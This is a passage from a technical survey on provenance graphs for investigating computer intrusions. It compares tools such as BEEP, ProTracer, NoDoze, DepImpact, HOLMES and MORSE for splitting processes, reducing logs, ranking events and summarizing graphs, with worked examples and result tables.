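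The second level is for programs such as the mail program Pine, whose outer loop only switches between screens. Pine stays in an inner loop while the user browses messages, so counting only iterations of the outer loop would put all the emails the user opened before leaving the message list in one unit.

Next, BEEP identifies the memory accesses that carry work from one unit to another. Units share a lot of memory, most of which has nothing to do with any particular request. Apache, for example, writes each finished request to a shared log buffer and updates the same counters every time. Treating these accesses as links would connect all the requests again. In contrast, each request has its own entry in the connection queue. BEEP therefore keeps an instruction only if it touches a different memory object in each unit and those objects pass data between units. In Firefox, 671 instructions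 accessed objects that could link units. Twelve met the test, and BEEP needed only two of them because the others duplicated their links.

BEEP then modifies the program so that it makes a special system call at each unit boundary and each chosen memory access. The ordinary audit system records these calls along with everything else.

Finally, BEEP builds the graph by reading the log backward, as BackTracker does, but it follows units instead of whole processes. In Lee and colleagues' example, the log has 12 entries, and an investigator wants to know why process 399 wrote a file called "keylog". Process 135 ran three units, labelled A, B and C here. Five entries only mark unit boundaries or belong to an unrelated process. BEEP handles the other seven as follows.

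| Entry | Event | What BEEP does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Process 399 writes "keylog" | Starts the trace here |
| 9 | Unit C starts process 399 | Adds process 135 and marks unit C as relevant |
| 8 | Unit C reads a memory address | Looks for the unit that wrote to it |
| 5 | Unit B writes to that address | Marks unit B as relevant |
| 4 | Unit B reads from network address y | Adds address y |
| 2 | Unit A writes to a different memory address | Ignores it |
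| 1 | Unit A reads from network address x | Ignores it |

Ordinary backward tracing would have kept address x, because process 135 read from it before starting process 399. The finished graph still shows processes, but each process node represents only its relevant units. The investigator doesn't need to know about the program's loops.

### How much smaller the graphs became

For the trojan attack, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and identified both the phishing email and the malicious website. Lee and colleagues also tried an older method that splits a process at every network read. Its graph had 145 edges but lost the path to the email, because Firefox had read the page in one thread and written the file in another.

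In a second case, an intruder broke into a file-transfer (FTP) server, installed a back door and altered the command shell's history file. The ordinary log was enough for tracing backward, since no long-running process lay on the path. Tracing forward was much harder because every later shell session had read the altered file, so everything done in those sessions looked like a consequence of the attack. BEEP put the reading of the history file in one unit and the user's later commands in others.

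The third case was a theft by an employee, who opened three secret files in the text editor Vim, copied text from one into a web page and downloaded the page at home. The ordinary log did not show which file had leaked or which of 38 connections had received it, but BEEP identified both.

| Case | Nodes before | Nodes after | Edges before | Edges after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, traced backward | 317 | 18 | 354 | 23 |
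| FTP break-in, traced forward | 860 | 5 | 2,135 | 4 |
| Theft of a secret file | 51 | 7 | 51 | 6 |

Lee and colleagues report that BEEP's graphs were on average 40.93 times smaller in these three cases. That figure matches the total number of nodes before (1,228) divided by the total after (30), so the FTP break-in strongly influences it. The reduction was about 7-fold for the theft, 18-fold for the trojan and 172-fold for the break-in.

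A broader test better shows the usual benefit. Lee and colleagues had someone outside the team use a modified laptop for 24 hours, then traced backward from 100 randomly chosen files. BEEP's graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average, with about 36 nodes and 67 edges. That is within the limit security engineers most often chose, 50 nodes per alarm, although most of these files were unrelated to an attack.

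BEEP slowed the tested programs by less than 1.4 percent and enlarged the log by 12.28 percent on average. Firefox's log grew most, by 37.1 percent, because a single click involves many units. The slowdown figure excludes the overhead of audit logging itself, and Lee and colleagues could not measure the slowdown for highly interactive programs such as Pine. The training runs were 10 to 200 times slower than normal runs, but each version of a program needs them only once.

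### Matching units to tasks

One iteration of a loop can be much smaller than anything a user would recognize as a task. In *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues recorded five minutes of browsing in Firefox, with 11 tabs and seven websites, and split the run by event loops. The graph had thousands of nodes because every scroll, mouse movement and timer had its own unit. The file-sharing program Transmission wakes once a second to check its downloads, so one download can also be split into thousands of units.

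They also found a problem with training. Their first training runs for Firefox did not include the "Go back" button, and the resulting graph broke off at a page where the user had gone back several times. Lee and colleagues had found that less thorough training made little difference, but their test of five programs did not include Firefox.

MPI avoids both problems by having a programmer mark the data structure that represents a task, such as a browser tab. The compiler then adds recording code wherever the program might switch tasks. Work that a tab hands to a background thread keeps the tab's label, so the tool doesn't have to discover each queue through training. In Firefox, the compiler used 36 annotations to instrument 6,867 places. Annotating a program took minutes to hours with the help of software that suggests which structures to mark.

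The programmer can mark several structures, which gives the investigator several views of the same run. Ma and colleagues describe an FTP server that accidentally exposed classified files to many users. Splitting the server's run by command, as BEEP does, gave a graph of 962 nodes. Splitting by connection gave 224 nodes, and splitting by user gave 78. The per-user graph is best for finding out who took which files, but it joins everything a user did, so it is less suited to explaining a single download.

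The improvement over BEEP was smaller in 13 attacks taken from earlier studies. MPI's graphs had on average 92 percent as many nodes and 83 percent as many edges as BEEP's, because those attacks followed simple paths that BEEP already showed concisely. MPI also needs source code, which someone has to annotate.

### Splitting a program without modifying it

Many programs already keep logs for their developers, with a line for each request or error. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) uses these logs to divide a run into units. The tool analyzes how the compiled program writes log messages, then attaches the messages to the provenance graph as the program runs. The messages also supply details that the audit log lacks, such as email addresses. The tool requires no training runs or work by developers, and the paper reports an average slowdown of 12 percent.

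The results depend on what the developers chose to log. Zeng, Zhang and Liang (2022) argue in *PalanTír* that application logs are an unreliable basis for security because few programs follow a clear logging standard and developers often decide what to log by trial and error. A missing or misleading log message can make a tool join two tasks or split one in the wrong place.

Milajerdi and colleagues' tool, ProPatrol, infers units from ordinary system calls. The researchers record an action, such as opening a tab, many times and find the longest sequence of calls that appears in every recording. That sequence marks the start of a unit. This works when a program is designed to keep its tasks separate. By default, the Chrome browser runs each page a user visits in a separate process. The mail program Thunderbird reads each email from its own position in the mailbox file, and the chat program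 Pidgin keeps a file for each conversation.

ProPatrol found the source of all five attacks that the researchers staged against these three programs, with an average logging overhead of 1.1 percent. But it assumes that only one unit is active at a time, so if two pages load at once, it could assign an event to the wrong page. Five attacks are too few to show how often that would happen. If the recordings share no common sequence, ProPatrol cannot split the program at all.

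### Tracking the data itself

A more precise alternative is to trace which inputs reached which outputs. PalanTír does this with processor tracing, which records the path a program takes but not the values it handles. It therefore analyzes the compiled program in advance to summarize how each short block of instructions moves data, using symbols for unknown values. It later combines these summaries with the recorded path to connect system calls in the audit log.

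In one test, an administrator used the download program Wget to fetch a batch of software that included a malicious installation script. Based on the ordinary log, any of 101 network requests could have been the source of the script, and PalanTír identified the right one. Across four staged attacks involving seven programs, it found every source and effect and reported no false ones. It could still miss sources or effects in other cases, because Zeng and colleagues limited how deeply it follows data through nested structures and function calls to keep the analysis manageable.

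PalanTír slowed everyday programs by an average of 3.7 percent compared with audit logging alone, but it slowed some processor-heavy benchmarks by up to 28 percent. Storage is a bigger obstacle, since the processor traces took up 98 to 112 gigabytes a day on a server that a student used daily. An organization can delete the traces after analyzing them, but it would have to analyze them soon after recording or keep an enormous archive.

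PalanTír also cannot handle programs with graphical interfaces or analyze code that a program generates as it runs. Browsers have both, so PalanTír would probably not have helped with Firefox in the trojan attack.

Record-and-replay systems such as *Rain*, by Ji and colleagues, reach a similar level of detail. Zeng and colleagues compared PalanTír with a later replay system from Ji's group on the same seven programs. Both gave correct answers for every attack, but the replay system took 0.9 to 238 seconds per program, while PalanTír took 0.2 to 18. Zeng and colleagues also consider replay too slow for programs that run many threads on several processor cores. *Rain* had low recording overhead on a standard benchmark, so the overhead seems to depend heavily on the program.

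### The cost of recording

Audit logging can slow a program much more than splitting its execution into units does. Ma, Zhang and Xu found in *ProTracer* that the standard Linux audit system, which BEEP uses, slowed programs by up to 43 percent. Their tool keeps BEEP's units but replaces the audit system with a lighter one and records far fewer events.

For each unit, ProTracer keeps a list of the sources that could have influenced it. When the unit reads a file, ProTracer adds the file to the list without writing to the log. It writes a log entry only when the unit does something with an effect outside itself, such as changing a file, sending data or starting a process. The entry includes the current list. In an example where a user opens a PDF file from the web and saves it, 15 events produce two log entries. Ma and colleagues argue that this loses no provenance, since a unit's output depends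 on all its earlier inputs.

In simulated daily use by five people, ProTracer stored about 13 megabytes a day, or 1.28 percent of what BEEP stored. Over three months on a server, it stored 0.84 gigabytes, compared with about 150 for BEEP.

The slowdowns in the table are not directly comparable, because some leave out the cost of the audit log.

| Tool | What it needs | Measured slowdown | Includes basic logging? |
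|---|---|---|---|
| BEEP | Training runs and a modified program | Under 1.4% | No |
| ProTracer | The same, plus its own logging system | Under 7% for servers, under 5% for other programs | Yes |
| MPI | Source code and annotations | Under 1% for most programs | No |
| ProPatrol | A program that keeps its tasks apart | 1.1% on average | Yes |
| PalanTír | A processor with tracing and analysis of each program | 3.7% on average for everyday programs | No |

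In forward traces of five staged attacks, ProTracer's graphs were also smaller than BEEP's, with 82 to 305 nodes compared with 148 to 864. All of them exceeded the engineers' limit of 50 nodes, even though both tools had split the processes into units.

### Where units fail

Splitting a process can remove true edges as well as false ones if the tool misses a link between two units. Background queues are especially risky because the work passes through memory that an ordinary audit log does not cover. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ProTracer can lose a path if its training runs miss such a link.

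When units share state, a tool risks either missing real dependencies or adding false ones. BEEP ignores memory that every unit touches, such as Apache's log buffer, on the assumption that nothing important travels through it. ProTracer applies a similar rule to files that a program opens at startup and keeps using, including its log files. Lee and colleagues warn against ignoring such files, since attackers can use them to pass information. Following every shared link is safer but may join the units back together, particularly in a program such as an AI agent, where later turns may build on earlier ones.

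Some programs have no clear loop, and others have deliberately obfuscated code. BEEP and ProTracer treat each such program as a single unit, which brings back dependency explosion if the program runs for long. Ma and colleagues consider this acceptable for malicious programs, which often fall into this group, because an investigator wants to see everything a malicious program did.

Methods that rely on a program to mark its own unit boundaries also need those markers to be accurate, and an attacker who controls the program can falsify or omit them.

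## Removing redundant events and ranking the rest

Splitting processes into units takes preparation for each program. An investigator who has only an ordinary audit log can instead shrink the graph through log reduction, which deletes or merges events that add nothing new, or ranking, which scores events so that the investigator sees only those that seem to matter. Mistakes in ranking are easier to correct because the investigator can lower the cutoff and look again, while an organization that reduced its log before storing it cannot recover the deleted events.

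### Merging repeated events

A program may make hundreds or thousands of system calls to read or write a single file, which Inam and colleagues describe as far more than an investigator needs to link the program to the file. Causality-preserving reduction, a method from Xu and colleagues, merges repeated events only if no new input reached their source in between.

| Time | Event | Result of the test |
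|---|---|---|
| 1 | The editor reads file A | Keep |
| 2 | The editor writes file F | Keep |
| 3 | The editor writes file F | Merge with event 2, since the editor read nothing in between |
| 4 | The editor reads file B | Keep |
| 5 | The editor writes file F | Keep, since F may now contain data from B |

The log shrinks from five events to four. Deleting event 5 as well would leave no path from B to F. Merging event 5 with the earlier writes into one event lasting from time 2 to time 5 would create a false dependency, because a copy of F made just before time 5 would appear to depend on B.

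The test is stricter than it needs to be. A program that copies a large file alternates between reading and writing blocks, so a read always falls between two writes. The test then rejects every merge, although all the data comes from the same file. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a looser rule called dependence-preserving reduction, which considers the whole graph and allows an event to be deleted if tracing would still reach the same nodes without it.

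The paper illustrates this with a log of 12 events. Process P downloads data from a.com and saves it as file C. P also connects to b.com and writes to a log file and a pipe, a channel between processes. Process Q reads from the pipe and writes to the same log file. Causality-preserving reduction can merge only two of the 12 events. The full version of dependence-preserving reduction leaves one edge between each connected pair, seven in total.

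A second version, called source dependence preservation, also deletes the edge from Q to the log file. P already connects both websites to that file, so tracing backward from the file still leads to both sites. But the graph no longer shows that Q wrote to the file. If an intruder had used Q to tamper with it, the investigator would find where the attack came from but not see Q's role in it.

The method replaces event times with extra nodes. P becomes two nodes, one for the period before it contacted b.com and one for the period after. File C connects to the earlier node, so no path leads from b.com to C, and a reader can see this without comparing times. In tests, each process or object needed an average of about 1.3 nodes.

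Hossain and colleagues report that the full version reduced the number of events 7-fold on average and the source version 9.2-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for causality-preserving reduction on the same data. They applied their method only to reads, writes and code loading, which typically make up over 95 percent of events, and kept every process start, renaming and deletion.

### Eight techniques on the same logs

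Inam and colleagues reimplemented eight reduction techniques and tested them on four sets of Linux logs. The logs came from attack-detection exercises organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The best single technique, source dependence preservation, removed 87.3 percent of the logs by size, and all eight together removed 90.7 percent.

Combining techniques helped so little because most of them remove the same repeated reads and writes. The best technique, for instance, removed every event that causality-preserving reduction removed. How much a technique removed also depended on what the machines were doing. The best technique removed 96 percent of Firefox's events in one set of logs and 21 percent in another.

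Some techniques delete whole kinds of activity instead of repeated events. LogGC removes events involving temporary files and other dead ends, on the reasoning that they did not affect the machine's current state. Its original version also removed network activity on closed connections. Inam and colleagues warn that this could erase evidence of data theft.

To test how useful the reduced logs still were, the researchers used one of the four sets to train and test three programs that detect unusual behavior. The table gives results for DeepLog, which checked the log one second at a time. Recall is the share it flagged of the seconds that contained attack activity.

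| Reduction | Share of log removed | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.1% | 24 |
| Causality-preserving | 22.0% | 80.7% | 29 |
| LogApprox, which merges similar file accesses | 60.8% | 76.7% | 47 |
| Dependence-preserving, full | 89.5% | 14.3% | 63 |
| Dependence-preserving, source | 92.5% | 14.3% | 78 |

Under the two heaviest reductions, DeepLog caught 4 of 28 attack seconds. The other two detectors were affected less and still recognized the attack, although this was easy because one test graph contained only attack activity and the other contained none. The exact percentages mean little because the test used a single set of logs with about 30 attack seconds, but the results went in the same direction for all three programs.

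The result is consistent with the guarantee of dependence-preserving reduction, which covers only what tracing can reach. DeepLog learns normal sequences of log entries, and the reduction removes most of those entries. An organization could avoid this conflict between reduction and detection by running its detectors on the full log and storing a reduced copy.

Reduction is more clearly useful for storage. Ordinary file compression alone shrank the logs 22.8-fold, while reducing the logs first and then compressing them shrank them 185.4-fold. Inam and colleagues estimate that a company with room for three days of logs could then keep a year and a half.

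A tenfold cut makes a large graph almost no easier to read. If reduction removes 90.7 percent of a graph with a million edges, 93,000 remain. In the path-finding experiment described earlier, most answers were wrong or unsure on graphs with 200 to 300 edges. Cutting a million edges to 200 is a 5,000-fold reduction, which merging repeats cannot achieve because the edges that remain are all different. BackTracker made an even larger cut, but by tracing from a single file and applying hand-written filters.

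In *Back-Propagating System Dependency Impact for Attack Investigation*, Fang, Gao and colleagues traced 15 attacks backward from the alert, producing graphs that averaged 1,080,305 edges. Merging repeated events less than ten seconds apart reduced the average to 631,293. On average, only nine edges per graph were critical, meaning that they represented the steps of the attack.

### Scoring paths by how rare they are

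To find those nine edges, a tool needs some assumption about what an attack looks like. A common one is that attacks involve unusual events. PrioTracker therefore follows rare events first and puts off nodes with many connections, so that an investigator with limited time sees the most promising paths early. Fang and colleagues point out that this could miss an attack through a browser, because browsers have many connections. Inam and colleagues add that an intruder might deliberately act in ways that PrioTracker ranks low, though they knew of no study of whether this would work.

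Rarity is a poor guide if a tool looks at events one at a time, because attacks include ordinary steps such as unzipping a file. *NODOZE*, by Hassan, Guo and colleagues, therefore scores whole paths. In the paper's example, an office worker installs ransomware, believing it is a PDF reader. The ransomware connects to other machines on the company network, which raises an alert. The computer slows down, and a support technician runs a diagnostic script that also connects to another machine, which raises a second alert. The two alerts look alike, but the first leads back to a download from an unfamiliar website and forward to a program that encrypts files, while the second is surrounded by routine diagnostic commands.

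NoDoze starts from a database of past events across the organization. For an event ε with a given source, destination and type, it calculates

*M*(ε) = (how often ε has occurred) / (how often that source has had an event of that type with any destination).

It counts an event at most once per machine per day, so an attacker cannot make something look normal by repeating it thousands of times on one machine. A path *P* of *l* events then gets a regularity score,

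*RS*(*P*) = ∏ IN(source*ᵢ*) × *M*(ε*ᵢ*) × OUT(destination*ᵢ*) × α, for *i* from 1 to *l*,

and an anomaly score of 1 − *RS*(*P*). For a process, IN is the share of days on which nothing new flowed into it, and OUT is the share on which nothing new flowed out. Files and network addresses get values based on their type and on lists of known threats. The factor α keeps long paths from scoring high just because they are long.

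Because NoDoze multiplies these values, one rare event can determine the score. With IN, OUT and α set to 1 for simplicity, three events with *M* = 0.9 give a regularity of 0.729 and an anomaly score of 0.271. If one of them has *M* = 0.01 instead, the regularity falls to 0.0081 and the anomaly score rises to 0.992. NoDoze sorts the paths by score and merges the highest-scoring ones into a graph, stopping where the scores drop sharply.

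The researchers tested NoDoze at a company with 191 monitored machines. Over five days, a commercial detector raised 364 alerts, 50 of them from attacks the researchers had staged. NoDoze could dismiss 84 percent of the false alarms without dismissing any true alerts. However, the researchers chose the cutoff using these same alerts, whereas a security team would have to set it in advance. NoDoze also reduced the graphs for ten of the attacks to between 8 and 23 nodes each, below the 50-node limit that security engineers most often chose. The ransomware graph, for example, went from 5,948 nodes to 19.

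NoDoze missed true edges in two of the ten graphs. In one, it recovered 88 percent of the process-creation edges and 84 percent of the data-flow edges. Part of that attack lay beyond the maximum path length, which an investigator can raise.

Hassan and colleagues assume that every true attack has at least one anomalous event somewhere before or after the alert. An intruder who used only the victim's usual programs in their usual ways would violate this assumption, and NoDoze would rank the attack among the false alarms. NoDoze can also mistake harmless events for suspicious ones when a program's normal behavior varies widely. If a browser has visited 1,000 addresses equally often, each has an *M* of 0.001, so all of its traffic looks rare. In one test case, NoDoze's graph included harmless browser and login connections for a similar reason.

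### Passing weight back from the point of interest

DepImpact, the tool that Fang and colleagues built, needs no record of past behavior. It compares each edge *e* with the point of interest, using three features:

- data size: 1 / (|*s*ₑ − *s*₀| + 0.0001), where *s*ₑ is the amount of data that moved along the edge and *s*₀ is the amount at the point of interest
- time: ln(1 + 1/|*t*ₑ − *t*₀|), where *t*ₑ and *t*₀ are the times of the two events
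- concentration: the number of edges leaving the edge's destination, divided by the number entering it

If an alert concerns a 50-megabyte file, for example, a 50-megabyte download shortly beforehand scores high on the first two. Size alone would not be enough, because each of the 15 graphs had, on average, 42,757 edges that carried about as much data as the point of interest.

DepImpact sorts the edges into two clusters and chooses the combination of features that best separates them. It treats the smaller cluster as the likely attack, because critical edges are few. It then scales the weights so that the weights of each node's outgoing edges add up to 1.

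The point of interest has an impact of 1, and every other node *u* gets the weighted sum of the impacts of the nodes it leads to:

*DI*(*u*) = Σ *DI*(*v*) × *W*(*u*, *v*).

Suppose process P has an impact of 0.9 and process Q has 0.1. A network address that sent data only to P gets 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. An address with a weight of 0.3 toward P and 0.7 toward Q gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. DepImpact ranks the starting points by these scores, traces forward from the highest, and keeps only what appears in both the forward and backward traces.

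The researchers compared it with other methods on their 15 attacks.

| Method | Average edges left | Average critical edges missed, out of 8.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging repeated events | 631,293 | 0 |
| PrioTracker | 49,003 | 2.0 |
| NoDoze | 16,778 | 1.5 |
| DepImpact | 234 | 0 |

DepImpact's graphs were about 72 times smaller than NoDoze's, but the comparison put the older tools at a disadvantage. PrioTracker was designed to order a search, and DepImpact's researchers used its priorities as a filter. For the attacks on their own machines, they gave NoDoze one day's log to learn from, whereas Hassan and colleagues had used ten days from 191 machines. Many harmless events were missing from the shorter history, so NoDoze treated them as suspicious. Its graphs had 8 to 23 nodes in its original test, and the contrast shows how much a method based on rarity depends on the records it learns from.

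About 225 of the 234 edges in DepImpact's output were still not critical. In one attack, where the intruder renamed a downloaded file to hide it, the tool cut more than three million edges to 809, of which 12 were critical.

Scaling the weights also makes some sources impossible to tell apart. If an address's only edge leads into a browser, that edge gets a weight of 1, whatever its size or timing, and the address receives the browser's full impact. By this formula, all websites that sent data only to the same browser process would receive equal impact. When Fang and colleagues opened more browser tabs during an attack, DepImpact missed no critical edges, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.15 with no tabs to 0.21 with ten.

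Fang and colleagues note that an attacker might also exploit the features by writing a malicious file in many small pieces, most of which would look normal. They suggest tracing from every write to the file, which would catch the pieces but give the investigator many more graphs to read.

### Counting the exploits a path would need

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) evaluates a path by how much of it an attacker could control. In the paper's example, an intruder takes over a web server, which writes to an error log. An administrator later displays the log with cat, a standard program. The graph has a path from the web server to cat, but the intruder could use that path to control cat only by finding a flaw in the program and writing something into the log that exploits it.

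HOLMES measures this with an ancestral cover. A set of processes covers a path if every process on the path is either in the set or descended from a member of it. The size of the smallest such set is roughly the number of programs an attacker would have to break into to control the whole path. The smallest cover here has two processes because the administrator started cat, but it would have only one if the web server had started cat itself. When several paths join two nodes, HOLMES uses the lowest number and calls it the path factor. It discards links whose path factor exceeds a preset limit.

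The tool applies this test to a set of rules for typical attack steps, such as running a file from an untrusted source or reading a password file. Steps that pass become the nodes of a new, much smaller graph. In one case, HOLMES summarized 10 million audit records in 16 nodes. It also gives the graph a score. It divides an attack into seven stages, takes the most severe step *S*ᵢ found in each stage, and raises an alarm if

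∏ *S*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ ≥ τ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of the stage and τ is a threshold. A low-severity step counts as 2, medium as 6, high as 8 and critical as 10, while an empty stage counts as 1. The web-server attack had three high-severity stages, two medium and one low. With all weights set to 1, its score is 8³ × 6² × 2 = 36,864. A single medium step on its own would score 6.

This scoring favors attacks with many stages. Hossain and colleagues observe that the ransomware attack in their study had only one of the stages HOLMES looks for, so it would be hard to distinguish from an isolated false alarm.

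The path factor can also mislead when an attacker doesn't need a second exploit. In King and Chen's bind attack, an intruder left a program on the machine and one of the researchers ran it out of curiosity. The path from the intruder to the running program has a factor of 2 because the researcher's session did not descend from the intruder's. HOLMES has a separate rule for running untrusted files, which should catch this case. It protects less against harm spread through ordinary data, such as a false figure that one program writes to a file and another copies into a report.

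### Letting suspicion fade

MORSE, a tool that Hossain and colleagues introduced in 2020, assigns data a level of suspicion and lowers that level as the data moves through harmless programs. Each file, network address and process has an integrity tag between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 is suspicious. Data from an unknown internet address starts with low integrity, while files already on the machine start with high integrity. A second tag of the same kind records how confidential the data is, so MORSE can raise an alarm when a suspicious process sends out confidential data.

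When a process *s* reads from a file or address *x*, the process takes the lower of the two tags:

tag(*s*) ← min(tag(*s*), tag(*x*)).

When it writes, the file can take on the process's suspicion in a weaker form:

tag(*x*) ← min(tag(*s*) + *a*, tag(*x*)).

The amount *a* is the attenuation. Between events, the tag of a harmless process also drifts back up toward a resting value *T*. After *n* periods, a tag that started at *v*₀ below *T* has become

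*v*ₙ = *v*₀ *d*ⁿ + (1 − *d*ⁿ) *T*,

where *d* is less than 1 and sets the speed of decay. The settings depend on how much MORSE trusts the process.

| Type of process | Attenuation per write | Time to close half the gap to *T* | Resting value *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.2 | 0.25 seconds | 0.75 |
| Benign program started by a suspicious process | 0.1 | 0.5 seconds | 0.45 |
| Suspicious | none | no decay | none |

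Suppose a benign process has an integrity tag of 0.15 after reading from the internet. This is 0.6 below its resting value, and the gap halves every quarter of a second. The tag rises to 0.45 after a quarter of a second and 0.60 after half a second, by which point the process no longer counts as suspicious. If it reads from an untrusted source again, the tag drops back immediately.

Attenuation adds 0.2 to the integrity score each time a benign program reads a file and immediately writes another. If the first file has an integrity of 0, the next three get 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The files with 0.2 and 0.4 are still treated as suspicious, but the one with 0.6 is not. Hossain and colleagues chose 0.2 because an attacker would need a very unusual file to get further. It would have to exploit a flaw in the first program, make that program write a file that exploits the second, and so on.

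These rules protect benign programs. MORSE treats a process as suspicious if the process runs or loads code from a low-integrity file, or if investigators trace several alarms back to it. The output of a suspicious process stays fully suspicious for as long as the process runs, so an attacker who controls it gains nothing by waiting or making extra copies.

For example, in the ransomware attack, the intruder disguised the malware as a cleanup program. The intruder logged in with a stolen password, which raised no alarm, and then copied the malware onto the machine. MORSE gave the file a low integrity tag because it came from an unknown address. Running the file raised an alarm, and MORSE marked the new process as suspicious. The process raised more alarms when it began replacing the user's files with encrypted versions, and MORSE traced them back to the program that had copied the malware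 in.

From there, MORSE traced forward through everything with an integrity of 0.5 or less. The malware had started a harmless system program, which started another. MORSE kept both in the graph but stopped at the second program's child processes, whose integrity tags had recovered to above 0.5. The graph also included the owner's backup program, because it had read the encrypted files. MORSE's graph had 39 nodes, compared with more than 3,000 for SLEUTH, an earlier tool from the same group that drops paths with a high total weight.

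Across ten kinds of attack in the DARPA exercises, fading tags made the graphs 35 times smaller on average, though the results varied widely. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme cases.

| Attack | Nodes without fading | Nodes with fading |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox backdoor | 11 | 11 |
| Malicious browser extension | 13,100 | 24 |
| Email attachment | 6,500 | 44 |
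| Hidden remote shell | 21,700 | 95 |
| Ransomware | 3,100 | 39 |
| Remote access with Metasploit | 2,300 | 14 |
| Malware in the operating system | 3,600 | 315 |
| Malicious web request | 470 | 288 |
| Tampered login server | 59,967 | 1,988 |
| Rootkits | 334 | 15 |

Six of the ten graphs were under the engineers' limit of 50 nodes. The login server's graph stayed large because the server kept running after the attack and anything it did could have been malicious. If an investigator had drawn the graph within ten minutes of the attack, it would have had 20 nodes.

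Hossain and colleagues report that at these settings no relevant nodes were missing and alarms fell 11.4-fold. They also tried stronger settings. With attenuation above 0.25, data that goes from the internet through a pipe and into a file ends up above 0.5, and MORSE begins to miss attacks that use the remote-login service. Decay could be four times faster before misses rose significantly. These margins leave some room for error, but they come from two exercises and may differ elsewhere.

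The method assumes that malicious input takes over a program quickly or not at all. Hossain and colleagues estimate that an exploit usually succeeds or fails within 50 to 200 milliseconds. But data can do harm without taking over the program that reads it. Suppose a benign program reads a malicious document with an integrity of 0 from the internet, receives no other input, and saves the document a quarter of a second later. The program's tag has risen to 0.375 by then, and attenuation lifts the saved file's tag to 0.575. The file now counts as benign, so if someone opens it the next day, its tag gives MORSE no basis for connecting that event to the original download.

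A queue could cause such a delay without any effort by the attacker. Attackers could also look for routine jobs that copy files several times, such as backups. Hossain and colleagues think a suitable chain of jobs would be hard to find. An investigator who suspects such a chain can mark more processes as suspicious or weaken the fading, then rerun the trace, which usually takes a fraction of a second.

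### Windows logs from commercial products

Most of these methods were developed on detailed logs, often from Linux. Companies, however, more often keep records from commercial monitoring products, and most workstations run Windows. In *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (2026), Liu, Inam and colleagues studied provenance graphs under these conditions. They staged a three-week exercise, with an attack in its second half, on a Windows server, a Linux server and four workstations that students were using for their daily work.

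The product the researchers used records that a process opened a file, but not when it read or wrote the file or when it stopped doing so. To avoid missing a dependency, they had to assume that data could flow between the process and the file at any time until the process ended. This assumption brings back false dependencies that event times would have ruled out. The interleaving test is also useless here, because the log contains no individual reads and writes to compare.

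Windows adds to the problem because many services that are part of the core system on Linux run as separate programs on Windows, and a log records every exchange with them. One service process was connected to more than 1,900 others. Programs also look up their settings in a shared database, the registry, and each lookup appears as an event. The attack on the Linux server produced a graph of 33 nodes, while the graphs for the five Windows machines had between 3,173 and 24,124 nodes.

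Liu and colleagues cut down provenance graphs with four rules based on knowledge of Windows. They ignored 80 system services after checking in the documentation that separate exchanges with each service do not affect one another. For services that do pass data along, such as the file explorer, they followed only edges within two seconds of the event they were tracing. They merged files and registry entries with similar names, and dropped any that only one process had accessed.

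| Machine | Nodes before | Nodes after |
|---|---|---|
| Windows server | 3,173 | 248 |
| Workstation 1 | 6,597 | 159 |
| Workstation 2 | 5,755 | 130 |
| Workstation 3 | 24,124 | 527 |
| Workstation 4 | 6,083 | 436 |

The researchers confirmed that every step of the attack was still present and connected. However, the rules could fail in other cases. The two-second limit was long enough for these machines, but a service that delays its work for longer would break the chain. If malware were the only program to open a secret document during the period, the last rule would remove the document from the graph, and the investigator would have evidence of a theft without knowing what was stolen.

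After a reduction of 91 to 98 percent, all five graphs still had well over 50 nodes, and Liu and colleagues found the attacks difficult to visualize. They expect better rules to help, and suggest tools that summarize attacks as a possible next step if such rules reach a limit.

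## Grouping nodes into a summary graph

Liu and colleagues' Windows graphs were still hard to visualize after reduction, but deleting more events could have removed steps of the attack. Grouping nodes shrinks a graph without deleting anything from the stored record. An investigator following an attack might see one node in place of four programs that packed, encrypted and uploaded a file, and open that node only if the details matter.

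A summary graph starts with a partition, which puts every node of the original graph in exactly one group. Each group becomes a node. Group A has an edge to a different group B if

*a* → *b* in the original graph, for at least one *a* in A and one *b* in B.

If one node leads to another in the original graph, the first node's group leads to the second node's group in the summary. However, the summary can also contain paths that match no path in the original.

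### How grouping creates false paths

Suppose a graph has four nodes and two edges, *a* → *b*₁ and *b*₂ → *c*, so nothing can pass from *a* to *c*. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are two runs of the same program, a tool might merge them into one node, B. The summary then shows *a* → B → *c*, so *a* appears to lead to *c*. A reader can detect the mistake from event times only if *b*₂ finished writing to *c* before *b*₁ received anything from *a*.

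Grouping also causes dependency explosion in the original graph, because an ordinary process node is already a group of execution units. Grouping nodes into a summary graph can therefore undo the splitting of processes into units.

A group is safe if every member that receives an edge from outside the group has a path to every member that sends an edge outside. If all groups are safe, any path in the summary from one group to another matches a real path between some of their members. Group B is not safe because *b*₁ receives an edge from *a* but has no path to *b*₂, which sends one to *c*.

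Much of the work on this problem concerns scientific workflows, in which researchers chain computing tasks together, such as downloading genetic sequences and then aligning them. A workflow view groups tasks into composite tasks, and it is sound if it preserves the flow of data between tasks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, warn that an unsound view can mislead people about where data came from. They repair such a view by splitting each unsound composite task into as few sound pieces as possible.

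Finding the smallest number of pieces is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Sun and colleagues instead aim for local optimality, meaning that limited changes to the split cannot reduce the number of pieces. Sun, Liu and colleagues also presented WOLVES, a tool that detects and repairs unsound views.

A sound view does not show which members of a group a path runs through. A path through a group of 200 files may involve only one of them. Soundness is also measured against the original graph, so a sound view preserves any false dependencies that graph contains.

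### Views built around chosen tasks

*On user views in scientific workflow systems*, by Davidson, Chen and colleagues, cites an estimate that provenance for a single workflow run can take up ten times as much space as the original input. To make such records manageable, Cohen-Boulakia, Biton and colleagues used composite tasks in the ZOOM system, which shows each user a view suited to their interests.

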